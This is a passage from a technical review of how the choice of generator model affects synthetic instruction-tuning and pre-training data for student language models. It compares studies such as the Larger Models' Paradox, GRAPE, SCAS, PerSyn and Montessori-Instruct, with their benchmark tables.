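Some differences between generators are small enough for a developer to cancel out by improving the prompt. Kim and colleagues spent more than two hours refining each of their main prompts. They also wrote quick prompts, in less than 10 minutes each, and versions that asked for output in JSON, a structured data format. They tested these with the three cheaper generators on creating and improving pairs. The quick prompts lowered PGR by an average of 4.0 percentage points and the JSON prompts by 4.5. With a quick prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 22.3 percent for creating pairs, slightly below the 22.8 percent that Llama-3.1-8B reached with a refined one.

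Quantity can also make up for a weaker generator. In mathematics and instruction following, 50,000 new pairs from GPT-4o-mini produced a better student than 10,000 from GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern in code. The main comparison fixes the number of examples, which favors expensive generators when a developer is limited by budget.

AgoraBench also departs from normal practice by not filtering its data, since most developers throw out the worst examples. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a set of tools for preparing training data, suggests that filtering matters most for weak generators. The researchers used generators with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained a separate four-billion-parameter student on each one's data, and measured the ROUGE-L similarity between the student's answers and reference answers. Filtering raised the score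 from 0.523 to 0.539 with the smallest generator, but only from 0.573 to 0.576 with the largest. The largest generator's unfiltered data still led to a higher score than the smallest one's filtered data. A separate score for faithfulness, however, hardly changed with the size of the generator. If filtering works the same way in AgoraBench, it would have helped Llama-3.1-8B more than the larger Llama models and would not have restored the expected order.

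### When a larger model writes worse data than a smaller relative

AgoraBench has only three models from one family, too few to support firm conclusions about size. Xu and colleagues gave the same 100,000 instructions to 20 response generators from seven families, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. They then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the responses.

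"Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning" reports that in several model families, a medium-sized generator produced better students than a larger one, contrary to the researchers' expectation. They call this the Larger Models' Paradox. For example, Gemma-2-9b was a better generator than Gemma-2-27b, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. The table shows the students' average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for these two pairs. The last row is for an eight-billion-parameter student that the researchers tested separately.

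| Student | Gemma-2-9b | Gemma-2-27b | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 | 25.2 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

Each pair has exceptions. Gemma-2-27b produced the better student twice, and Llama-3.1-405B once. Many of the gaps are small. To see how much scores vary by chance, Xu and colleagues trained the Minitron student on four random samples of 80,000 examples from the same data, and its average ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. This 0.9-point range is larger than any gap between the two Llama generators for the five small students. For those students, it is safer to call the two generators about equally good, although Llama-3.1-405B has nearly six times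 as many parameters as the other.

Other pairs support the paradox more firmly. All five small base models scored higher when trained on data from Phi-3-Small than on data from the larger Phi-3-Medium, by up to 2.3 points. They also scored higher with data from Qwen2-7B than with data from Qwen2-72B, by up to 2.6 points.

Small generators can also produce much worse students than large ones. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the 20 generators, produced the worst student for four of the five base models. The student based on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.3 when trained on data from Qwen2-1.5B and 18.8 when trained on data from Qwen2.5-72B. The reversals described above are all smaller than three points. Qwen2.5-72B was also a better generator than the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions for every student. The researchers rank it and Gemma-2-9b as the best two overall. A later study, *Find Your Optimal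 Teacher* (2025), also found that smaller generators often suit small students better, but that Qwen2.5-72B did well with different kinds of students.

### Better responses still make better students

Scoring a model's responses predicts how good its training data will be much better than the model's size or test scores do. Xu and colleagues had three reward models score every generator's responses, then compared the resulting rankings of generators with the ranking of the students trained on their data. The best reward model had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the students' results, and the other two averaged 0.80 and 0.57.

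The title *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* is accurate only if "stronger" means larger or better at benchmarks. Generators whose responses scored well with a good reward model did generally produce stronger students. Reward scores could not explain why some smaller generators produced stronger students than larger ones in the same family, because scores rose with generator size in every family except Phi-3. Xu and colleagues think the missing factor is compatibility, or how well the responses suit the student, but adjusting for it raised the average correlation only from 0.87 to 0.89.

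The 0.87 may be inflated, however, because the reward models and the LLM judges behind both benchmarks do much the same job. If both favor long or neatly formatted answers, they will agree even when the student has learned nothing more useful. Response length alone had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the students' scores. A test with checkable answers would settle the question better, but Xu and colleagues studied only general instruction following and did not extend their conclusion to mathematics or complex reasoning.

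### Sampling several responses and keeping the best

A developer might get better training data from the same generator by sampling several responses to each instruction and keeping the best, but the gains so far have been small. In the experiment described earlier, Xu and colleagues' Minitron student did almost as well with randomly chosen responses from Gemma-2-9b as with the best of five. For both this student and a second one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, avoiding the worst responses helped more than choosing the best. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 17.4 with the best responses, 16.8 with random ones and 15.1 with the worst.

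Xu and colleagues also varied how randomly the generator chose words by changing its temperature and top-p, a setting that controls how many of the most likely words it can choose from. Raising either could improve the student, which the researchers attribute to more varied responses. The gains were small where they give exact figures. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raised both students' averages by about 0.2 points compared with always choosing the most likely word.

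Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, repeated the best-of-five test with newer models. They paired three generators (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-3-27b) with three students and used about 250,000 instructions from real users. A large open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the best response in each set of five. Training on these responses improved the student's score on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, in seven of the nine pairings. The average gain was 1.3 points, with students scoring between 30 and 61. Making the data this way took about 10 times as much compute as using single responses, measured as processing time multiplied by memory.

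Their single-response results also include a newer comparison of generator sizes. On WildBench, the students trained on data from Qwen3-8B scored 44.0, 60.2 and 30.4, and those trained on data from Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 42.3, 57.3 and 30.7. The larger model again had no clear advantage, but this comparison is a poor test of size because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token.

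### More post-training can make a better generator

Comparisons between models usually change several things at once, such as size, pre-training data and writing style. Ichinose and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using two versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, as generators. One had been through SFT only, while the other had also been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Both answered the same instructions, and the researchers trained two base models on each set of responses.

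The fully trained version was a much better generator. The student based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.0 on WildBench when trained on the fully trained version's responses, compared with 32.6 when trained on the SFT-only version's. The student based on Qwen3-8B scored 55.2, compared with 39.8. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were also higher, rising from 28.4 to 41.0 percent for the Llama student and from 35.8 to 47.0 percent for the Qwen student. These gains are many times the standard errors the study reports for similar students.

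The researchers attribute the gains to reinforcement learning, which had made the generator more capable and its responses more refined. Another possibility is that the later training stages had taught the generator to write the kind of answer that LLM judges like, and the students copied it. Length probably had some influence, since the ordinary win rates rose by about 23 points and the length-controlled ones by 11 to 13, but the length-controlled gains are still large. This is the clearest case here of a stronger generator producing a better student, though it concerns only one small model.

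The study's own method, contrastive decoding, can partly make up for a weaker generator. It compares the generator's word probabilities with those of its base model and chooses words that instruction tuning has made more likely, excluding any that the tuned model rates as improbable. With this method, responses from the SFT-only version gave the Llama student a length-controlled win rate of 41.5 percent, about the same as the 41.0 percent from the fully trained version's ordinary responses. The student's WildBench score rose only from 32.6 to 34.7, so the method closed less of the gap on that benchmark.

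### Do the reversals persist with newer generators?

The reversals seen in the 2024 studies also occur with newer models and benchmarks. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents, using three generators' answers to the same questions to train three versions of the student. On CL-bench, a test of this skill, the generators Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.2 scored 27.0, 23.9 and 20.9 percent. The student scored highest when trained on Qwen's answers, with 22.8 percent, compared with 19.8 for GLM's and 19.7 for Kimi's. It scored only 13.7 percent before training, so the choice of generator mattered less than having the data. Qwen3.8-2.4T also belongs to the same family as the student, which may have helped.

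An LLM judge graded those answers, but a reversal also appeared on a test that doesn't need one. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve computing problems by typing commands. They collected about 8,100 successful runs from each of four generators on the same set of tasks, then used the runs to train students with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, checks whether an agent has completed each task.

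| Generator | Generator's own score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best solver, but the models trained on its data were the weakest. The best ones were trained on data from DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst solver. Yang and colleagues think this is because Claude works too efficiently to be a good model to copy. It often changes a file without looking at it first, whereas DeepSeek inspects files and checks results as it goes. DeepSeek made a relevant inspection before 13.4 percent of its actions, compared with 2.5 percent for Claude.

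To test this explanation, the researchers left some of DeepSeek's turns out of the 32B student's training data. Leaving out the relevant inspections lowered the student's score from 20.6 to 17.2 percent, while leaving out the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1 percent. DeepSeek's shortest successful runs gave slightly better students than its longest successful runs on the same tasks, so longer runs were not better in themselves.

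The same pattern appears in mathematics, though it is less extreme. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine generators on three sets of problems, using Qwen2.5 students of three sizes. The students trained only on questions that all nine generators had answered correctly, so no student learned from wrong answers. More accurate generators still did not consistently produce more accurate students.

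Both experiments leave out one of the main advantages of a strong generator. To compare the quality of the solutions, the researchers kept only the problems that every generator solved and discarded the harder ones that only the strongest could solve. A developer would normally keep those too. At the success rates in the table, one attempt at each of 10,000 tasks as hard as Terminal-Bench's would give about 6,900 successful runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3,900 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither experiment tests whether the extra and harder examples would make up for Claude's less instructive solutions.

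## Can a generator be matched to its student?

Methods that match training data to a particular student usually raise its test scores one to four points above those from the best rival method. The matching itself may not produce these gains, because some of the methods also pick data that would be better for any student.

### Why a better response can be harder to learn from

A response can be better than anything the student would write and still be a poor example to train on. Xu and colleagues compare this to giving a college textbook to primary school children. Suppose two generators correctly explain why sunsets are red, one using the inverse fourth power of the wavelength and the other saying that air scatters blue light more than red. The second explanation would be far more predictable to a small student. Xu and colleagues proposed the compatibility hypothesis, that such predictable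 responses are easier to learn from, to explain the Larger Models' Paradox.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) gives a more technical reason. Instruction tuning uses very few examples compared with pre-training. If those examples are unlike anything the student would write, training has to change the student a lot based on little evidence, and the student may forget what it had learned or pick up accidental patterns. The paper's method, GRAPE, collects responses to each instruction from several models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. The paper doesn't recommend training a student only on its own responses, since that could reinforce its biases and teach it nothing new.

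Xu and colleagues' results give some support to the hypothesis. The table shows three students' average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when trained on responses from three generators.

| Student | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.9 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.7 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 6.2 | 10.4 |

The first two generators are the instruction-tuned versions of the first two students. Each was the best of 19 generators for its own base model, ahead of a model at least 24 times its size, but neither was the best for the other students. Generator quality alone can't explain that pattern. The pattern has little practical use, since a developer who already has an instruction-tuned version of the student doesn't need to train another. A later section covers matching by family in languages other than English.

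### Adjusting the reward for compatibility

To predict which generator will suit a student, Xu and colleagues combine quality and compatibility in one number, the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the generator's responses, and $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss counts, and the researchers use 3. Suppose one generator's responses have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The first has a CAR of 10/4, or 2.5, and the second has a CAR of 9/3.4, or 2.65. The second generator wins although its responses are worse, because the student finds them more predictable. (The formula only makes sense for positive rewards. With a negative reward, a higher loss would raise the CAR.)

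The table compares how well CAR and the reward model alone rank the generators. It shows each measure's rank correlation with the students' actual results, using a stronger and a weaker reward model.

| Student | Stronger reward model | CAR with the stronger model | Weaker reward model | CAR with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
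| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.746 | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.886 | 0.891 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.889 | 0.804 | 0.798 |

Adjusting for compatibility adds very little here, and switching to a better reward model made several times as much difference. With the stronger reward model, about 70 percent of CAR's small average gain comes from one student, Qwen2.5-3B, and the other four gain less than 0.01 on average. With the weaker reward model, CAR is slightly worse on average than the reward model alone, although the paper describes it as better. The value of $\beta$ is also adjustable, so if the researchers chose 3 after seeing these results, even the small gain may be overestimated.

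### Is loss a good measure of compatibility?

CAR may add little because compatibility matters little, or because loss measures it poorly. Xu and colleagues also tested the student's perplexity on the responses, which rises and falls with the loss. Perplexity alone had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the students' results, and close to zero for Qwen2.5-3B.

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several base models write text without a prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each model's output. The student gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often made the student worse. The student's average loss was almost the same on its own text (9.10) and on Llama's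 (9.01), but its own text improved its reasoning and Llama's did not.

This is good evidence that loss can fail to reflect what makes a text suitable, but it may not apply to instruction data. A loss of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of more than 8,000, and ordinary answers to instructions are far more predictable to the student than that.

Loss looks more useful for comparing correct answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE on about 80,000 reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. They collected extra answers from six models and filtered out the wrong ones. Students trained on the most probable answers did better than students trained only on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six. The average gain was 3.6 points for Mistral-7B, 2.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and as much as 13.8 for one student. Training on three times as many answers per problem, without selection,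 also gave worse results than GRAPE. Some of the gain over Llama-3.1-405B's answers may come from variety, because GRAPE draws on several models.

A different approach is to write responses that already sound like the student's own. *TESSY*, a method from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), does this by having the generator and the student write each response together, as the section on reasoning describes.

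### Choosing among correct answers

Hu and colleagues also select single answers, but with a more elaborate measure than loss. They began with the comparison of nine generators described earlier and kept only the questions that all nine had answered correctly. This left 6,739 of 7,473 training questions from GSM8K, 4,951 of 7,500 from MATH and 11,258 of 39,315 from DeepScaleR, a harder collection. A generator's accuracy still did not reliably predict its student's, so the way an answer was written evidently mattered too.

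Their method, Student-Centric Answer Sampling (SCAS), estimates how much each answer would change the student. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change. The squared size of the gradient is a sum over pairs of tokens, and these pairs can lie within the answer, within the question or across the two. The part from pairs within the question is nearly the same for every answer, so the researchers ignore it. Calculating the rest exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by running the student once over the text:

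$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question. The student represents each token internally as a vector. These vectors are scaled to length one, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are their averages over the answer and the question. The first term is large when the answer is unexpected and its tokens have similar representations. The second is large when the answer and the question are both unexpected and have similar representations. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and values around 0.4 to 0.6 generally worked best.

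For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, $d_Q$ is 2, $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2$ is 0.6 and $\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q$ is 0.4. An answer with a loss of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.28. If only the loss changes, to 0.8, the score rises to about 0.51. SCAS would select the first answer because its score is lower.

For mathematics, the whole procedure works as follows:

1. Thirty generators answer each question, and a language model removes answers with a wrong result or faulty reasoning. About 25 answers per question remain for MATH and 17 for DeepScaleR.
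2. The student calculates the cost of each remaining answer.
3. The program sorts the answers by cost, divides them into five groups and picks one at random from the cheapest group.
4. The student trains on the chosen answers. The updated student then calculates the costs again, for three rounds in all.

Picking at random from the cheapest group worked better than always taking the single cheapest answer, probably because the score is only an estimate.

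The researchers tested SCAS on four mathematics benchmarks and two instruction-following benchmarks. With SCAS, the Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 24.2, 52.4 and 60.3, or 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5 points higher than with GRACE, the strongest rival method. GRACE, from *In Good GRACEs* (2025), also uses gradients but picks one generator for the whole data set. On two Llama 3.2 students, SCAS beat the best rival method by 4.2 and 3.7 points. Most of these differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

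The results are less informative about how much the complicated score adds to plain loss. The 7-billion-parameter student scored only 20.6 percent on GSM8K with a rival method that selects answers by perplexity, compared with 89.4 percent with SCAS. But when the researchers compared each method's ranking of answers with the true gradients, the average correlations for this student were 0.844 for SCAS and −0.838 for perplexity. These nearly opposite correlations suggest that the perplexity method was choosing the most surprising answers, and that ranking the least surprising ones first would give almost the same order as SCAS. In a separate test on MATH, a version of the score that used only the loss terms did worse than the full score, so the vectors seem to add something.

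Hu and colleagues also tested whether pooling the answers of several strong generators could replace selection. On MATH, the three Qwen students scored 3.1 to 4.7 points lower with the best pool than with SCAS, even though the pool contained several answers to each question. But the comparison favors SCAS because its scores come from the main experiment, which used 30 generators and all the training questions, while the pools came from nine generators and left out the questions that some of them got wrong.

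The students had already been instruction-tuned before these experiments. The main results show that SCAS was the best of the methods tested, but not how much the students improved, because they omit the students' scores before the extra training. In the instruction-following experiments, all ten responses per instruction came from one generator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so SCAS matched responses to the student without any choice of generator.

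### Choosing a generator before anything is written

SCAS needs every generator to answer every question and then discards nearly all of the answers. PerSyn, the method introduced in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, avoids most of this work by predicting which generator will suit the student best for each prompt and having only that generator write a response.

The prediction comes from a small model called a router. To train it, the researchers have all the generators answer 2,500 prompts and give each response a combined score:

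$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{quality} + 0.4 \times \text{learnability}$$

Quality is a reward model's rating for chat and whether the answer is correct for mathematics. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student gives the response's tokens, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The router learns from pairs of responses. It gives each generator a number and uses the difference between two generators' numbers to predict how likely one is to score higher than the other.

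With 20 generators and 100,000 prompts, the usual approach would need two million responses. PerSyn would need 50,000 to train the router and at most another 100,000 for the data set. The router seems accurate enough, because students trained on its choices did about as well as those trained on the responses with the highest actual scores.

The table shows average scores over three chat and three mathematics benchmarks. "Strongest" means Llama-3.1-405B for chat and DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, and "random" means a generator picked at random for each prompt.

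| Student | Strongest | Random | CAR | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.5 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

PerSyn scored highest for every student, 0.9 to 1.8 points above CAR. The paper reports its gains as relative percentages, which look larger. For example, a gain of 7.5 percent on MATH for the Llama student is a rise from 22.8 to 24.5, or eight or nine more correct answers out of 500. A gain this small on one benchmark is weak evidence, but PerSyn did better on nearly every benchmark and also in chat tests of four students with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

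CAR may also have been a weak baseline. For chat, it selected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the generator for Llama-3.2-3B. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, that generator ranked eighth of 19 for the same student, which averaged 6.2 when trained on its responses and 10.8 when trained on those of Gemma-2-9b. A measure can rank many generators well overall and still rank the wrong one first. For every student, random assignment did at least as well as the strongest generator, so part of PerSyn's lead over the strongest generator comes from using other generators for some of the data.

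### Training the generator to help the student

Instead of selecting responses or generators, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, change the generator itself. Their generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their students were Llama-3-8B and the much smaller TinyLlama-1.1B. The generator first wrote about 10,000 trial examples. For each one, the researchers trained the student on that example for a single step and measured how its loss changed on a reference set:

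$$\text{influence} = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

An example that lowers the reference loss from 1.50 to 1.49 has an influence of 0.01 and counts as helpful, while one that raises the loss has a negative influence and counts as harmful. The researchers collected 6,792 pairs, each made up of a helpful and a harmful instruction that the generator had written from the same prompt. They used direct preference optimization on these pairs to make the generator more likely to write helpful instructions. The tuned generator then wrote 10,000 new examples to train the student.

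After two rounds of this, the larger student had a length-controlled win rate of 56.8 percent against a student trained on data from the original generator. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, won 55.0 percent against the same opponent by the same measure. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the three students scored 7.1 with the tuned generator, 6.5 with the original and 5.9 with GPT-4o. For the smaller student, the tuned generator and GPT-4o were nearly tied on win rate, at 54.5 and 54.0 percent.

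A cheap generator can therefore catch up with a much stronger one after some training. But the generator in this study may not have learned to suit one particular student. Four other students, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all did better when trained on the data tailored to TinyLlama than on the original generator's data. The tuned generator also wrote fewer simple commands, such as translating a sentence, and more complex requests, a change that would probably help most students.

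Which examples count as helpful also depends on the reference set. Li and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4, so an example scored well if it made the student better at predicting GPT-4's writing. The judge in AlpacaEval 2 was also a version of GPT-4, which may have inflated the student's scores. The gains on MT-Bench may be inflated for the same reason, but the larger student also improved slightly on GSM8K, whose answers can be checked, from 58.8 to 60.1 percent.

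### What matching costs and where it may fail

All of these experiments used small students, the largest with 14 billion parameters and most with fewer than 8 billion. If strong generators' responses cause problems because they are too unfamiliar to small models, matching may matter less for larger students, but none of these studies tested that.

Preparing the data can also take more work than a gain of a few points is worth. Selecting answers with SCAS takes the 7-billion-parameter student only about 80 seconds per 1,000 questions, but that doesn't include producing the candidates, and 30 generators had to write 1.5 million of them for the 50,000 questions in one of its training sets. Montessori-Instruct adds about 5.8 seconds of processing per example for the larger student, and PerSyn needs a separate router for each student and each type of task.

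Developers can sometimes avoid generating new responses by reusing published data, since many data sets contain different responses to the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues found about 350,000 such instructions, with just over a million responses, in the data for two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama-3.1-8B trained on responses selected with GRAPE scored 3.5 points higher than the SFT version of Tulu 3, which has the same base model, using a third as much data and half as many training passes.

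Later training may also reduce the benefit of matching. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers produced the best student on CL-bench, but after reinforcement learning, students that had started from different generators' answers scored about the same on that test. On CL-bench Life, a related test less like the training data, the student that had started from Qwen's answers still led the one that had started from GLM-5.2's, by 13.8 to 9.1. Qwen was also the stronger generator on that test, so in this case the student of the more able generator kept its advantage.

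A more basic danger is that the student may learn the least from the responses that are easiest to learn. A response that the student would have written anyway has a very low loss, so training on it barely changes the student. In mathematics, a correctness filter limits the problem because even a familiar answer must be right, but open-ended requests have no such check. In the PerSyn experiments, students trained on responses selected only for learnability did worse than students trained on responses selected only for quality. Students did best when the selection used both.

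## When does the choice of generator matter little?

AgoraBench found large differences between generators, but in several other experiments, replacing one generator with another barely changed the student's score. In most of these experiments, the generator reworked material that already contained the facts, such as a web page or a set of image labels, and every model compared was good enough to do that. However, some of the studies were too small or too indirect to show that the generators were equally good.

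### Untuned GPT-3 could write questions but not answers

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, generated their data in two steps. First, a model was given three example tasks and wrote a fourth, with an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer (for example, that it must be "True" or "False"). Then a model wrote the output. The usual generator for both steps was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. To test how much this choice mattered, the researchers swapped in the original GPT-3, first for the first step alone and then for both. Each time, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 2,000 examples and scored its answers to human-written tasks by ROUGE-L, averaging over three random seeds.

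| Model that wrote instructions and inputs | Model that wrote outputs | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

The drop of 4.5 points in the second row is well outside the margins of error (0.3 and 0.7), but changing the prompt could change the score by as much. When text-davinci-002 wrote all the data, scores ranged from 41.9 to 46.9 across five different sets of three example tasks. In the lowest-scoring set, only one of the three examples had constraints, and most of the tasks the model wrote from that set had none.

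The figure fell to 4.1 because GPT-3 often began with the right answer but then continued into repetition or unrelated text. Honovich and colleagues note that a program might have trimmed these outputs, though they did not try it. The prompt may be part of the cause, since GPT-3 had written usable outputs for *Self-Instruct*, but here it saw only the task, with no worked answers to imitate. Even so, the experiment suggests that a generator needs some minimum ability, and that the minimum was higher for writing answers than for writing questions.

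### Rewriting web pages for pre-training

Some of the clearest evidence that the choice of generator has little effect comes from pre-training experiments, so it applies to instruction tuning only by analogy. In these experiments, a generator rewrites web pages, for example as questions and answers, and another model trains from scratch on a mixture of original and rewritten text.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, compared four generators while developing BeyondWeb, a rewriting method from the data-curation company DatologyAI. Each generator produced 10 billion tokens of rewritten text using the same prompt. The researchers added 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text to each set and trained a one-billion-parameter student on each mixture. The table shows each generator's benchmark average and its student's average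 on 14 benchmarks.

| Generator | Generator's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.0% | 48.9% |

A student trained on the web text twice, with no rewriting, scored 45.5 percent. Rewriting the text with any of the four generators raised the score by 3.4 to 4.4 points, so the choice of generator changed the result by at most one point. The generator that was weakest on benchmarks produced the best data, but four models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

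Changing what the generator did to the pages mattered more than changing the generator. The student scored 46.7 percent when an 8-billion-parameter model only summarized the pages and 49.2 percent when Llama-3.1-8B rewrote them. The full BeyondWeb method, which uses many rewriting styles and better source pages, reached 50.4 percent. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that the method matters more than the model.

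Generator size did matter at the lower end. Students scored 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 percent when the generators were Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, respectively. The gain over unrewritten text was about twice as large with the eight-billion model as with the one-billion model, but most of that difference came from the step from one to three billion parameters.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, extended the range of generator sizes to 70 billion parameters. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages as polished prose and as questions and answers. They trained about 200 one-billion-parameter students on mixtures in which 0.5 to 20 percent of the text was rewritten, and measured each student's loss on other text. Data from the 8-billion-parameter generator consistently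 gave a lower loss than data from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion-parameter generator's questions and answers were about as useful as the 8-billion one's, and its polished prose was consistently worse. The researchers suggest that the largest generator may have followed the prompt less faithfully, varied its writing less or added habits of style, but they did not test these explanations.

Both studies found little or no benefit from generators larger than about eight billion parameters, though Maini and colleagues tested only one, with 14 billion. The two studies' results differ for the three-billion-parameter model, which was nearly as good as the larger one in the first study and clearly worse in the second. This may be because the second study measured loss, which can show small differences that a benchmark average hides. Small students score close to chance on some benchmarks, whatever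 their training data. Even after a trillion tokens of training, 50 times as many as in the generator comparison, the best of DatologyAI's one-billion-parameter models scored only 56 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50. But a lower loss may not make a model more useful, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that loss is not the final goal. Their mixtures were also at least four-fifths ordinary web text, which reduces any difference between generators.

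A model can rewrite a page about sunsets without knowing why they are red. It only needs to understand the page and follow the prompt, and a model with eight billion parameters can apparently do both. Maini and colleagues expect the size of the generator to matter much more for textbooks that a model writes from its own knowledge.

### Turning image labels into conversations

The choice of generator also mattered little in *Instructify* (Hansen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested replacements for GPT-4 as the generator of LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of conversations about images. GPT-4 had written the conversations from human annotators' captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Hansen and colleagues gave the same kinds of annotations to two open-weight models and trained the same student, a model that reads images and text, on each version of the data. The student's average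 score over 12 benchmarks was 52.4 percent with GPT-4's conversations, 52.9 with Gemma 2 27B's and 52.2 with Llama 3.1 70B's.

The three results are close, but the researchers changed the pipeline as well as the generator. The new pipeline arranges the labels in a tree, removes facts that a conversation has already used and checks each answer against the labels. In a manual check, the tree cut the share of incorrect conversation turns from 18.5 to 9.8 percent. The new pipeline could therefore have made up for weaker generators. Gemma and Llama used the same pipeline, so the 0.8-point gap between them better isolates the generator's effect. The conversations were also only part of the student's training data, and the rest stayed the same.

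An average over 12 benchmarks can also hide large differences on individual ones. About three-quarters of Gemma's small lead over GPT-4 came from one benchmark, on low-level features of images, where the student scored 52.4 percent with Gemma's data and 47.2 percent with GPT-4's. Over the other 11, the lead averaged less than 0.2 points.

Another replacement in the same study, that of LLaVAR, shows how much the source material matters. LLaVAR is a set of 16,000 GPT-4 conversations about images that contain text. Adding the original set to the student's training data raised its average by 1.4 points, while adding Gemma's version raised it by 0.7. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the student scored 53.1 percent with the original and 47.4 percent with Gemma's version. But Hansen and colleagues had also switched to different software for reading the text in the images, and a generator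 can't write about words the software missed.

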